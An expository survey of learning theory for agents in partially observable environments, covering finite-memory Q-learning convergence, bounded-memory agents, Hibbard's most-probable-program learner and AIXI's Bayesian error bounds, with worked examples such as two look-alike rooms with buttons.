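Suematsu and Hayashi give two limit theorems. Both assume that the agent uses one policy π while it learns, and that the process of hidden states, actions and perceptions is ergodic under π. Unlike Theorem 26 of Hutter and Sunehag, both theorems allow the data to come from a POMDP whose states can't be determined from any finite window of the history.

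By the first theorem, the logarithm of a tree's score, divided by time, converges to −H, where H is the average uncertainty about the next perception, given the leaf and the action. The agent therefore ends up with a tree that predicts as well as any candidate. Extra memory never increases H, so the largest tree predicts at least as well as any other candidate. If the environment needs more memory than the largest tree holds, the agent's chosen tree still predicts as well as the largest.

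The second theorem gives the limits of the estimates. Let P(i | s, a) be the true probability of perception i after action a in hidden state s. For leaf l, the estimate converges to

Σₛ P(i | s, a) · Prπ(s | l, a).

The weight Prπ(s | l, a) is the fraction of times the hidden state is s when the agent takes action a at leaf l. Estimates of expected rewards converge to the same kind of average. If the leaf determines the hidden state, one weight is 1 and the estimate is correct. Otherwise the weights depend on π.

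### Two rooms that look alike

Suppose two rooms look alike and each has a button. The button works with probability 0.9 in the first room and 0.1 in the second. The agent sees whether a push worked but not which room it is in. Its tree has only a root, so it keeps a single count for both buttons. After each push, it either pushes the same button again or walks through the door to the other room and pushes the button there.

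One agent walks through the door after 3% of its successful pushes and 13% of its failed ones. It therefore leaves the first room after 4% of its pushes there and the second room after 12%, so it makes three quarters of its pushes in the first room. Its estimate of the success rate converges to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Another agent leaves the first room after 12% of its pushes there and the second room after 4%. It makes only a quarter of its pushes in the first room, so its estimate converges to 0.3.

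Both estimates are best in class, since no other single number better predicts the results of the same agent's pushes. But the button's probability of working is not 0.7 or 0.3 in either room, so neither model is correct everywhere. Neither is correct even on the path taken, because the agent's history contains evidence about the room that the model does not use. Each model matches only the long-run frequency with which the button works under one way of acting.

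This becomes a problem when the agent uses the model to change its behaviour. If the first agent took up the second one's habits and still predicted 0.7, encoding its outcomes would take 1.37 bits per push, compared with one bit if it treated the button as a fair coin. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem: an agent can gather statistics on transitions between observations and solve for the best policy, but the new policy changes the transition probabilities.

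Suematsu and Hayashi's algorithm does change its policy as it learns, so their theorems do not cover a full run. They tested it in a grid world with 50 states, among the largest such problems in the literature at the time. The agent could sense only whether each of its four sides had a wall, so many squares looked the same. A move failed with probability 0.2. Reaching the goal earned the agent 10 points and sent it back to a random starting square, while walking into an obstacle lost it one point. The largest tree had a depth of five, and the agent updated its policy after every ten visits to the goal. Its reward, averaged over ten runs of about 10,000 trials, came close to that of an agent that sees its exact position. The experiment shows that a short memory can be enough for good behaviour in a maze, but it did not test whether the learned probabilities were correct.

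### What Q-learning converges to

Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove a similar result for an agent that never writes down a model. In *Q-learning*, the agent keeps a table of the expected future cost of each action u in each perceived state s. After each step it updates one entry:

Q(s, u) ← (1 − α) Q(s, u) + α [c + β minᵥ Q(s′, v)].

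Here c is the cost the agent has just incurred, s′ is the next perceived state, β is the discount factor, and α is a step size that shrinks as the number of visits to the entry grows.

The perceived state can be anything the agent chooses to track, even if it lacks the Markov property. The theorem mainly requires that long-run averages over perceived states, actions and costs converge, and that every pair of perceived state and action make up a positive share of the run. The table then converges with probability 1 to the optimal table for an MDP whose transition probabilities are the long-run frequencies of the agent's own data. These probabilities are therefore again averages over whatever is hidden.

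Their example is a machine with a hidden fault that comes and goes. When the fault is present, the machine will be broken in the next cycle whatever the agent does. When the fault is absent, a working machine keeps working and any repair succeeds. In each cycle, an absent fault stays absent with probability 0.9, and a present fault clears with probability 0.4. The agent sees only whether the machine is working, and explores by repairing it with probability 0.5 in each cycle.

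The long-run frequencies imply that repairing a broken machine succeeds with probability 0.53, which is an average over two cases. If the machine has only just broken, the fault was present in the previous cycle, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.40. If the machine was already broken in the previous cycle, the probability is 0.58. The agent learns to repair a broken machine at once, but following this policy makes its estimate wrong. Its repairs then succeed only 40% of the time, because a machine that the agent always repairs is broken only when the fault was present in the previous cycle.

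An agent that also remembers whether the machine was working one cycle earlier learns to wait a cycle before repairing. Its average discounted cost in simulation is about 1.59, compared with 1.66 for the agent without this memory.

Convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. According to *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), Perkins and Pendrith showed in 2002 that when states look alike, an agent that never converges can outperform one that does.

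### When old observations lose their influence

The hidden state matters less if the agent remembers more and the distant past soon becomes irrelevant. Kara and Yüksel (2021) made this precise in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality* for an agent whose perceived state consists of its last N observations and actions.

Someone who knew the environment's rules could use the observations to keep updating the probabilities of the hidden states, a calculation called a *filter*. The filter is *stable* if two people who start from different beliefs, but see the same observations and actions, come to agree. An agent that learns from windows in effect replaces its true belief at the start of each window with the long-run average under its exploration policy. If the filter is stable, this replacement hardly matters by the end of the window.

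Let L_t be the expected disagreement at the end of a window that starts at time t, for the worst policy. When the agent uses the policy it has learned, its expected extra cost compared with the best policy is at most

2‖c‖/(1 − β) · Σₜ βᵗ L_t,

where ‖c‖ is the largest possible cost per step. If costs are at most 1, β is 0.9 and the disagreement never exceeds 0.001, the bound is 0.2, out of a total discounted cost of up to 10.

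In the house with two buttons, the two agents' models become more alike if both agents remember their recent pushes and any use of the door in between. With no memory, they disagree by 0.40 about the probability that the next push will work. The disagreement shrinks to 0.17 if they remember one push, and averages 0.09 with two pushes and 0.05 with three. Both models also approach the true probabilities, even though the agents still have different habits. Filter stability thus removes most of the dependence on the policy.

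It does so only on average. If the agents remember one success and one failure in the same room, the evidence cancels out and they still disagree by 0.40. With a memory of two pushes, this happens 18% of the time. Kara and Yüksel point out that a theory requiring small errors after every possible history would be too strict for most POMDPs.

Kara and Yüksel name two usual sources of stability. The hidden state may change so randomly that its past soon stops mattering, or the observations may reveal enough about the state. The buttons are an example of the second. Proofs based on the second source often show only that the disagreement eventually vanishes, not how fast. If the agent sees a signal once and needs it a thousand steps later, neither source helps unless the window is that long.

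In *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) return to learning by counting. Their agent acts at random for one long run, counts how often each window follows another, uses the counts to estimate an MDP, and then plans with it. They assume that after any action, each hidden state comes next with probability at least a, and that each hidden state produces every observation with probability at least b. The error from using a window of length m then shrinks in proportion to (1 − Sab)^(m−1), where S is the number of hidden states.

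The first assumption ensures that, under every policy, the past has less and less effect on the hidden state as time goes on. It excludes the house with two buttons, where an agent that stays put never changes rooms. The second assumption ensures that every window occurs often enough to count.

Longer windows need more data. With two hidden states, two actions and a = b = 0.25, bringing the shrinking factor below 0.01 takes a window of 36 steps, but each extra step multiplies the run length the guarantee requires by about 64. For a fixed window, halving the estimation error takes about four times as much data, as in a fully observed MDP, whereas earlier guarantees required sixteen times as much.

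### When a table is too large

When windows are long or observations are continuous, the agent cannot store a separate cost estimate for each possible window. In *Learning POMDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Finite Memory*, Kara (2025) instead has the agent estimate costs as a weighted sum of d chosen features of the window.

When the agent only evaluates one fixed policy, the weights converge if the starting point's influence on the joint process of window, hidden state and action decays exponentially. The agent can ensure this by occasionally acting at random, if the hidden dynamics mix well enough. One part of the remaining error depends on filter stability and the other on the features. Even if some choice of weights is accurate to within λ, the bound on the error from the features can be much larger than λ. For example, the bound is 111λ with a discount factor of 0.9, ten features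 and a value of 0.1 for the measure of how distinct the features are.

Learning the best policy is harder. The agent collects data under its exploration policy but estimates the cost of always choosing the action that looks best, and this mismatch can prevent the weights from converging. Kara proves convergence if the two ways of acting are similar enough, but calls this condition restrictive in practice. The condition is unnecessary if the features represent costs and dynamics exactly or simply divide the windows into groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) also lists such grouping among the few cases in which Q-learning is sure to converge. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) extends the analysis of windows to neural networks.

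### Hidden modes that leave no trace

More memory does not help the agent identify a hidden state that has no effect on what it sees. In *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Amiri and Magnússon (2025) study an environment that switches at random among m hidden modes, each with its own transition probabilities. They prove that for any method of guessing the current mode from the observed history, there is an environment in which the guess is right with probability 1/m, no better than picking a mode at random.

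The proof uses an environment in which all m modes have the same transition probabilities, and the new mode in each cycle is equally likely to be any of them. The history therefore contains no information about the mode. The agent can still predict as well as it could if it knew the mode, because the mode doesn't affect what it sees. The theorem limits what an agent can learn about the mechanism, as with the lamp that one or two coins might control.

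Amiri and Magnússon conclude that methods for estimating the hidden mode do not apply in their setting. Their proof does not establish this for modes that behave differently. The two rooms with buttons can serve as such modes. If both rooms are equally likely at first, an agent that knows both success rates can identify the room correctly 97% of the time after three pushes in one room.

### A fixed number of memory states

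The learners described so far forget old perceptions, but they keep counts that grow without limit, which a real computer cannot store. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a *bounded agent* as one with finitely many internal states, where a state includes the agent's parameters and update rules as well as its memory. Such an agent cannot keep refining an average forever, so the paper proposes other definitions of convergence. In one, an agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states that could produce its future behaviour stops falling.

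Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, asks how well an agent with M memory states can learn which of N possible worlds it lives in. The agent knows how likely each signal is in each world. In every period it guesses the world, receives a signal and moves to a new memory state. Its guesses do not affect the signals, so it cannot fail by exploring too little. With unlimited memory, a Bayesian agent would become certain of the true world.

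Suppose the agent stays in one of the two rooms forever and has to work out which. If it has two memory states and always guesses the room its last push suggests, it is right 90% of the time and never improves. With a third state between the two, it can be right almost 98.8% of the time. It moves one step toward the room each outcome suggests, except that when it is in an outer state and the outcome suggests the other room, it moves only with a small probability. The agent does better as this probability gets smaller, but at zero it would stay forever in whichever outer state it reached first, so no best design exists.

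A window of recent outcomes uses memory states far less efficiently. Remembering the last two outcomes takes four states, and an agent that guesses at random when they conflict is still right only 90% of the time. Remembering the last three takes eight states and raises accuracy to 97.2%, but an agent with three well-designed states is right more often.

For a fixed set of worlds, Leung proves that the loss from wrong guesses shrinks at least exponentially as the number of memory states per world grows. When memory is scarce, it can be best to ignore some worlds. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds and three memory states, and each signal is twice as likely in the world it points to as in either of the others. An agent that always guesses the world its last signal points to is right half the time. If it instead uses all three memory states to distinguish the first two worlds, it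 is right about 53% of the time on average, although it is always wrong in the third. In this comparison, ignoring a world no longer helps once each signal is at least three times as likely in the world it points to as in either of the others.

Two agents with the same prior beliefs and the same endless sequence of signals can disagree forever because one has more memory. Leung shows that, under some further conditions, the share of correct guesses tends to zero if the number of possible worlds grows at least as fast as the number of memory states.

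### Limited information about the past

Another way to limit an agent is to restrict how much information its state contains about its history. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, call this limit the agent's *capacity* and write L(c) for the lowest long-run prediction error that an agent of capacity c can achieve. They want test environments in which L(c) falls as a power of 1/c. If L(c) is proportional to 1/c, for example, an agent needs ten times the capacity to cut its error to a tenth.

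They prove that the error has two parts. One comes from useful information that the agent had but dropped, and the other from useful information in new observations that it never took in. An agent with only one count for the two buttons has the second kind of error, because it ignores what the last push reveals about its room.

An agent with limited capacity can keep being surprised even when its environment has fixed rules, because it has forgotten things that would have let it predict what it sees next. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that update by one simple rule and can carry out any computation. The agent sees only some of the cells. An agent that stops updating its state in an environment like this misses information it could have used, so a good agent never stops learning. But if every part of the history is equally informative, the agent can do just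 as well by keeping what it has and ignoring the rest. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) also finds continual learning useful in environments whose rules never change.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that capacity in this sense is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. It instead makes the agent part of the environment, as a computation that runs inside a larger one. The agent's limits then follow from its place in that environment, so the designer does not have to cap its information separately.

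## Choosing the most probable program: Hibbard's finite learner

Unlike the approaches so far, which limit the agent's memory, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) limits the environment's. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, assumes that the environment is a program that uses random numbers and a fixed amount of memory. Given its history, the agent picks the most probable program of this kind. It considers all such programs, so nobody has to guess in advance how much memory could matter. These programs include the even process, which no fixed window can capture.

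### The case for a finite world

AIXI, Hutter's universal agent, averages over all programs for a computer with an endless memory tape. No program can decide in general whether another program on such a computer will ever finish, so no real computer can carry out AIXI's calculation. Hibbard argues that the endless tape causes this difficulty and that physics gives no reason to assume one. Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter, or 10¹²⁰ if gravitation is included. The larger figure grows with the square of the universe's age, so a limit of 10¹²⁴ bits would remain valid for a trillion years. Hibbard's argument would work with any finite limit.

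Hibbard's candidates are *finite stochastic loop programs*. Their arrays have fixed sizes, their functions never call themselves, and the number of times each loop runs is set before it starts. They can also draw truly random numbers. Such a program always finishes, and its code determines an upper limit on its memory use.

Each program is equivalent to a finite MDP whose state is the contents of the program's memory. The agent sees only the program's output, so it faces a POMDP. Hibbard prefers programs to tables of transition probabilities because a rule written once in a program can apply to many situations. Suppose each of a thousand lamps keeps its current state with probability 0.9 in every cycle. A table needs a row for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of lamp states, and the agent will hardly ever see the same combination twice. In a program, one short rule covers all the lamps, and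 the agent gets a thousand samples of that rule every cycle.

### Scoring a program

Given a history h, the learner chooses the program

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|),

where P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the perceptions in h in response to its actions, and |q| is the length of q in bits. The factor 2^(−|q|) is the program's prior probability. In Hibbard's programming language, no program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the priors add up to at most 1. By Bayes' theorem, λ(h) is the program with the highest posterior probability.

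Hibbard's learner minimises |q| − log₂ P(h | q), the same kind of trade-off as in Hutter and Sunehag's cost function. But his programs contain their probabilities, so changing a probability means switching to another program.

Hibbard's main example has two hidden states, s0 and s1, two actions, a and b, and two possible perceptions, 0 and 1. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state and perception:

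| State and action | s0, see 0 | s0, see 1 | s1, see 0 | s1, see 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s0, b | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| s1, a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The program starts in s0. Suppose the history is (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1), so the agent took action a and saw 1, took a again and saw 0, then took b and saw 1. Two paths through the hidden states could have produced this. The program may have stayed in s0 for two cycles and then moved to s1, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024. Or it may have moved to s1, back to s0 and to s1 again, with probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding the two gives the history a probability of 0.224 under this program.

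### Why the search ends

There are infinitely many programs, but the learner has to examine only finitely many. For any history, one candidate is a lookup table that prints exactly the perceptions the agent has seen. If the lookup table is n bits long, its score is 2^(−n), because it gives the history probability 1. A program longer than n bits has a lower score even if it also gives the history probability 1. The learner can therefore find λ(h) by checking every program of at most n bits (Hibbard's Proposition 4.1).

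An earlier version of the proof, in Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, uses a prior of 4^(−|q|) because its programming language allows one program to be the beginning of another. Averaging over all finite programs would require an infinite sum, which a computer can approximate to any precision but never finish.

The lookup table can also be more probable than the two-state program at first. The table grows by about one bit for every binary perception, while a code based on the two-state program grows by about 0.90 bits if the agent acts at random. If the two-state program is 200 bits longer than the fixed part of the lookup table, the code based on it becomes shorter than the table after about 2,000 cycles. An exhaustive search is infeasible by then, since there can be about 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and each further bit can double the number. Hibbard offers the search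 as a theoretical tool and calls it impractical for learning.

### Only finitely many rivals matter

Hibbard next asks whether λ(h) is q, the program that generates the perceptions, when the agent picks every action uniformly at random. Proposition 4.2 shows that the learner has to rule out only a limited number of other programs.

Another program q′ scores higher than the true program q only on histories where P(h | q) is less than P(h | q′) · 2^(|q|−|q′|). For a given sequence of actions, the probability that q′ scores higher is the sum of P(h | q) over these histories. The sum of P(h | q′) over the same histories is at most 1, so this probability is at most 2^(|q|−|q′|). A program ten bits longer than the true one therefore has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher, however long the history is.

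The priors of all the programs add up to at most 1, so for any ε above zero, the priors of all but finitely many programs add up to less than ε · 2^(−|q|). The learner then chooses one of these programs with probability below ε. The remaining finite set can still be enormous. If q is 100 bits long, the set may contain 10³⁰ programs no longer than q. For each of those, the bound on the probability that the learner chooses it is 1 or more, so the bound excludes none of them.

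In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) prove a stronger version of Hibbard's bound for learners that only observe. The same ratio of priors limits the probability that a rival model ever becomes as probable as the true one. Hibbard's bound applies to each history length separately, which would allow a rival to do so repeatedly.

### Separating two programs by a statistic

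Proposition 4.3 gives a way to eliminate the remaining rivals one at a time. It requires a number f(h), computed from the history h. As the history grows, the average of f(h) must tend to different limits depending on whether q or q′ is true, and its standard deviation must tend to zero in both cases. The probability that q′ beats q then tends to zero.

To prove this, Hibbard takes the midpoint between the two averages. Once the history is long enough, both averages are at least L standard deviations from the midpoint. By Chebyshev's inequality, each program then gives a probability of at most 1/L² to the histories on the other program's side. If q is true, the history therefore falls on the side of q′ with probability at most 1/L². On q's own side, q′ gives the histories a total probability of at most 1/L², so by the argument of Proposition 4.2 it wins there with probability at most 2^(|q|−|q′|)/L².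 The total probability that q′ wins is therefore at most (1 + 2^(|q|−|q′|))/L², which tends to zero because L can be made arbitrarily large.

The statistics are the frequencies of short stretches of history. If the program has a unique essential communicating class when the agent acts uniformly at random, the frequency of every such stretch tends to a fixed number and its standard deviation tends to zero. These frequencies therefore distinguish two such programs if at least one stretch has a different long-run frequency under each.

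Under random actions, the two-state program moves from s0 to s1 with probability 0.6 and from s1 to s0 with probability 0.8. It therefore spends 4/7 of its time in s0 and 3/7 in s1. The next perception is 1 with probability 0.6 when the program is in s0 and 0.25 when it is in s1, so the overall frequency of 1 is 4/7 × 0.6 + 3/7 × 0.25 = 0.45.

A coin that gives 1 with probability 0.45 produces 1s as often as the two-state program, so counting 1s cannot distinguish them. However, they differ in how often they produce two 1s in a row. The coin does so with frequency 0.45² = 0.2025. After a 1, the two-state program is in s1, where another 1 is less likely, two thirds of the time. A second 1 therefore follows with probability 0.367, and the pair has frequency 0.45 × 0.367 = 0.165.

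After 10,000 cycles, the standard deviation of the pair's frequency is about 0.005 under either program, and the halfway line at 0.184 is more than three and a half standard deviations from both averages. The data clearly favour the two-state program by this point, but Hibbard's bound also contains the ratio of the priors. If the coin's program is 100 bits shorter, this ratio is about 10³⁰, and the bound is uninformative until about 10³³ cycles have passed. The learner itself needs far fewer cycles because it compares the probabilities of whole histories. The two-state program saves about 0.09 bits per cycle, so it makes up for 100 extra bits in about 1,100 cycles. The proposition is useful for showing that a rival program loses in the limit, but not for estimating when.

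The two propositions together give Hibbard's main result. If every candidate program has a unique essential class under random actions, then, with a probability that tends to 1, the learner's program agrees with the true one on the long-run frequency of every stretch of history. These stretches contain both actions and perceptions, and an agent that acts at random tries every short sequence of actions repeatedly, so the two programs also agree on how often each perception follows each sequence of actions.

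### Why the learner may never choose the true program

Even so, the learner may never choose the true program. One reason is that a shorter program may give every history the same probability as the true one does. For the lamp that one or two coins might control, the learner will prefer the program with one coin even if the mechanism uses two, but this mistake does not harm its predictions.

The other reason is that the agent may see part of the environment only at the beginning. Hibbard points out that a program can pass through states that it never visits again. If chance makes those early observations misleading, a wrong program can remain more probable than the true one forever, so the probability of choosing the true program need not tend to 1.

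For example, in the house with the locking door, the agent starts in the first room, where the lamp is on with probability 0.8. If it acts at random, it leaves after each look with probability 1/2, so there is a 2/3 chance that the lamp is on every time it looks. In that case, a program in which this lamp is always on gives the history a higher probability than the true program does. It is probably also shorter, since it doesn't have to specify the number 0.8. After the door locks, the two programs make the same predictions, so no later observation favors the true one.

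Hibbard's condition allows this house because the second room is its only essential class. It excludes a house whose entrance hall has two doors, each of which locks behind the agent. If one room's lamp is on 80% of the time and the other's 30%, the long-run frequency depends on which door the agent took, so its standard deviation does not tend to zero and the proof fails.

Agreement on frequencies can also be too weak a standard. A lamp that alternates every cycle has the same long-run frequencies whether it starts on or off, but the two versions make opposite predictions in every cycle. Proposition 4.3, applied to frequencies, does not distinguish them, but the learner can, because the wrong version gives the first perception probability zero.

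### Predictions without identification

*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves a stronger result about such a learner than Hibbard's argument establishes. If a list of models includes the true one and every model has a prior above zero, then with probability 1 the most probable model's predictions about the entire infinite future converge to the true probabilities. The theorem does not require ergodicity. Hutter extends it to agents with any fixed policy, and Hibbard's learner is a special case.

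The proof uses the ratio of the probability that a rival model assigns to the history to the probability that the true model assigns to it. With probability 1, this ratio converges to a limit. If the limit is zero, the true model eventually scores higher than the rival, and the learner stops choosing the rival. If the limit is above zero, the rival's predictions must converge to the true ones. Any model that the learner keeps choosing therefore predicts correctly. For infinite lists of models, the proof also shows that the learner is unlikely to choose very complex models infinitely often.

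In the house with the two locking doors, the learner's predictions thus become correct for whichever room the agent has entered. If the agent acts at random, every short sequence of actions remains possible, so the predictions for any fixed number of steps ahead converge whatever the agent does next. They may still be wrong about a room the agent can no longer reach.

However, the learner may never settle on one model. Poland and Hutter construct an example with two models, one of them true, in which the learner keeps switching between them forever with probability at least 3/4. The two models' predictions become more and more alike, so the switching does less and less damage. Poland and Hutter also cite Andrew Barron's 1985 result that a learner eventually identifies the true model if each model gives probability zero to the endless sequences that any other model typically produces.

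An agent that chooses a single program can also learn slowly. Poland and Hutter bound the total expected squared error of the predictions over all time. If the true program has |q| bits, the bound is 21 · 2^|q| for predictions from the most probable program, but only |q| ln 2 for the average over all programs. For a program of 100 bits, the bounds are about 10³¹ and 69.

Predicting with only the simplest model can cause many more errors than letting all the models vote. Hutter considers deterministic models, which the learner discards as soon as they make an error. Suppose that a lamp burns out after an unknown number of cycles, and that the learner considers earlier failures simpler. Its simplest remaining model then always predicts that the lamp will fail in the next cycle. If the lamp lasts for 1,000 cycles, the learner is wrong 999 times. A weighted vote of all the remaining models is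 wrong at most about 20 times, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. A large total error is not always a problem, though. In one of Poland and Hutter's coin examples, the total is very large only because small errors shrink slowly.

### Actions that serve a goal

Hibbard's propositions assume random actions, but an agent that uses its model to pursue a goal will not act at random. Suppose an agent in the two-state environment wants to see as many 1s as possible. If it always takes action a, it sees a 1 in 53% of cycles, compared with 45% if it always takes b. But if it first tries a in state s1, it will see a 0. A simple program in which a always produces 0 may then look best. If the agent plans with this program, it will keep taking b and never discover its mistake. Hutter warns that the policy with the highest estimated value often explores too little, even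 though the estimates of that policy's own value converge.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) has the agent explore before it pursues its goal. The agent switches to pursuing its goal when its predictions are accurate enough, or at a time its designers choose, and it may return to exploring later. However, accurate predictions during exploration are little evidence that the agent can predict the results of actions it did not explore.

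In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the learner only watches while other agents, which the designers consider safe, talk to people and act in the world. A second agent then uses the learned model to choose its own actions. The watched actions are not uniformly random, so Propositions 4.2 and 4.3 do not apply. Hutter's theorem covers the watched agents if their policies are fixed, but it guarantees correct predictions only for what follows from their behaviour, and the second agent needs predictions about actions they may never have taken.

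### A limit beyond any lifetime

A program with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, so even a small finite environment can take too long to learn. Suppose a 100-bit counter controls a lamp. The counter goes up by one every cycle, and the lamp comes on only when the counter returns to zero. The program is short and has a unique essential class, so Hibbard's result applies. But at a billion cycles per second, the lamp comes on once in about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Until it does, the shorter program "always off" fits the history perfectly.

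The number of states does not always determine how long learning takes. The thousand lamps with one shared rule have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but a learner can estimate the rule quickly. The counter is hard to learn because the evidence for it comes late.

A short program may also need more memory than the agent has. The prior penalises a program's length but not the memory it needs to run. According to Lloyd, an accurate simulation of the universe would need at least as many bits as the universe holds, so an agent inside the universe could not run one. Some later work takes memory into account. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that also relies on a single most probable model, and its main proof assumes that certain unwanted models need more memory than a perfectly accurate one.

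In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard notes that the resources needed to compute λ(h) grow exponentially with the length of the history, and he considers inaccurate models and limited computing power more serious problems than undecidability. He also assumes that histories have a maximum length. The search for the best program is still finite under this assumption, but Proposition 4.3 no longer applies because it requires the history to grow without limit. Knowing how good the model is when the history ends would require a bound on the error after a given number of cycles, and Hibbard's propositions provide no useful one.

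## The Bayesian agent AIXI: correct on the path taken

A learner that relies on the single most probable program can make many errors before it finds a good one. A Bayesian agent keeps all its candidate programs and averages their predictions. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, does this with every computable environment. Its predictions about the path it takes become correct even if no situation ever recurs, but its beliefs about other paths can stay wrong forever and can themselves be the reason it never tests them.

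### A weighted average of environments

A *Bayesian mixture* starts from a finite or countably infinite list of environments. Each environment ν on the list has a prior weight w(ν) above zero, and the weights add up to 1. If an agent takes the actions a₁, …, aₙ, the mixture ξ gives the perceptions e₁, …, eₙ the probability

ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ).

Write ν(h) for the probability that ν gives to the perceptions in a history h, given the actions in h. After h, Bayes' theorem changes the weight of ν to

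w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h).

An environment therefore gains weight when it gave the agent's perceptions a higher probability than the mixture did. Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms and doesn't know which. The lamp is on with probability 0.8 in one room and 0.3 in the other. With equal weights, the agent expects the lamp to be on with probability 0.55. If it then sees the lamp on, the weight of the first room rises to 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, and the agent's probability that the lamp will be on in the next cycle rises to 0.66.

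The prior has a grain of truth if the true environment μ is on the list. In that case, the mixture gives every history at least w(μ) times its true probability, because the term for μ is part of the sum and no other term is negative:

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h).

Misleading perceptions can still lower the weight of μ for a while, but the probability that it ever falls to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1%.

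### AIXI

AIXI's list contains every computable environment and some others, including programs that may stop without producing another perception. The prior weight of an environment ν is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν.

To choose an action, AIXI compares policies by their *value*, which is the expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V_ν(π, h) be the value of policy π in environment ν after history h. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

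Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V_ν(π, h).

This calculation covers whole policies, including those in which AIXI tries something and then reacts to the result. AIXI therefore explores, but only when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it gives up to get it.

Hutter describes AIXI as parameter-free and as assuming only that its environment is computable, and argues that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, treats Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and calls it "theoretically well understood".

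No computer can run AIXI, or any other learner that succeeds on all computable sequences. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives Shane Legg's argument for this. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, another program can run the predictor and always output a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

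### A limit on the total error

A derivation gives an upper bound on a Bayesian agent's total prediction error over its life. At each step, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the mixture's probabilities for the next perception are from the true ones. It is the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's probability, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

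Let the agent follow any policy π in the true environment μ, and add up the expected divergences over the first n steps. The probability of a history is the product of its one-step probabilities, so the logarithms of the one-step ratios add up to the logarithm of a single ratio for the whole history. The total is therefore

E[ln(μ(h)/ξ(h))],

where the average is over the histories of length n that π and μ produce together. The probabilities of the agent's own actions would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Since ξ(h) is at least w(μ) · μ(h), the ratio is never more than 1/w(μ). Hence

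total expected divergence ≤ −ln w(μ).

The bound does not depend on n, so it holds for all time. If the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−20), the total is at most 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 nats. Poland and Hutter's bound for the average over all programs, |q| ln 2, has the same form.

Leike's thesis and other work convert such totals into limits on the number of errors. If the total is 13.9 nats, the expected number of steps at which the agent's probability for some event in the next step is off by more than 0.1 is at most 693. If the environment is deterministic and the agent always bets on the perception it considers most likely, it loses at most 20 bets, for the same reason as in the weighted vote on the lamp that burns out. Suppose instead that a lamp is on with probability 0.8 in every cycle. Even someone who knows this will guess wrong in a fifth of all cycles. A theorem about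 binary predictions in Leike's thesis implies that an agent that starts with a weight of 2^(−20) on the truth makes, on average, at most about 46 more wrong guesses than that person over all time.

The derivation does not require states to recur or frequencies to converge. Counting does not help predict the lamp that comes on only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, but a Bayesian agent that gives this rule a prior weight of 2^(−20) loses at most 20 bets on it. The rule is a single hypothesis about the whole sequence, so every cycle provides evidence about it, even if nothing repeats. The bound also holds if a door locks behind the agent or the environment's behaviour changes permanently at step 1,000, provided the prior gives positive weight to a program that makes the same change.

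The bound limits the total error but not how late an error can come. The lamp controlled by a 100-bit counter can still surprise the agent when it first comes on after 40 trillion years. When AIXI's prior is used to predict a computable sequence, it always leaves some probability that the pattern is about to break, and the probability it gives to the correct next symbol tends to 1 more slowly than any computable function.

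### From the next perception to the whole future

For a learner that only observes, Ray Solomonoff proposed the mixture over all computable sources in 1964. The bound then becomes Solomonoff's theorem. For every computable source, the total expected divergence is at most K ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the source. Choosing another universal programming language changes K by at most a constant, so in prediction the choice affects only how long learning takes.

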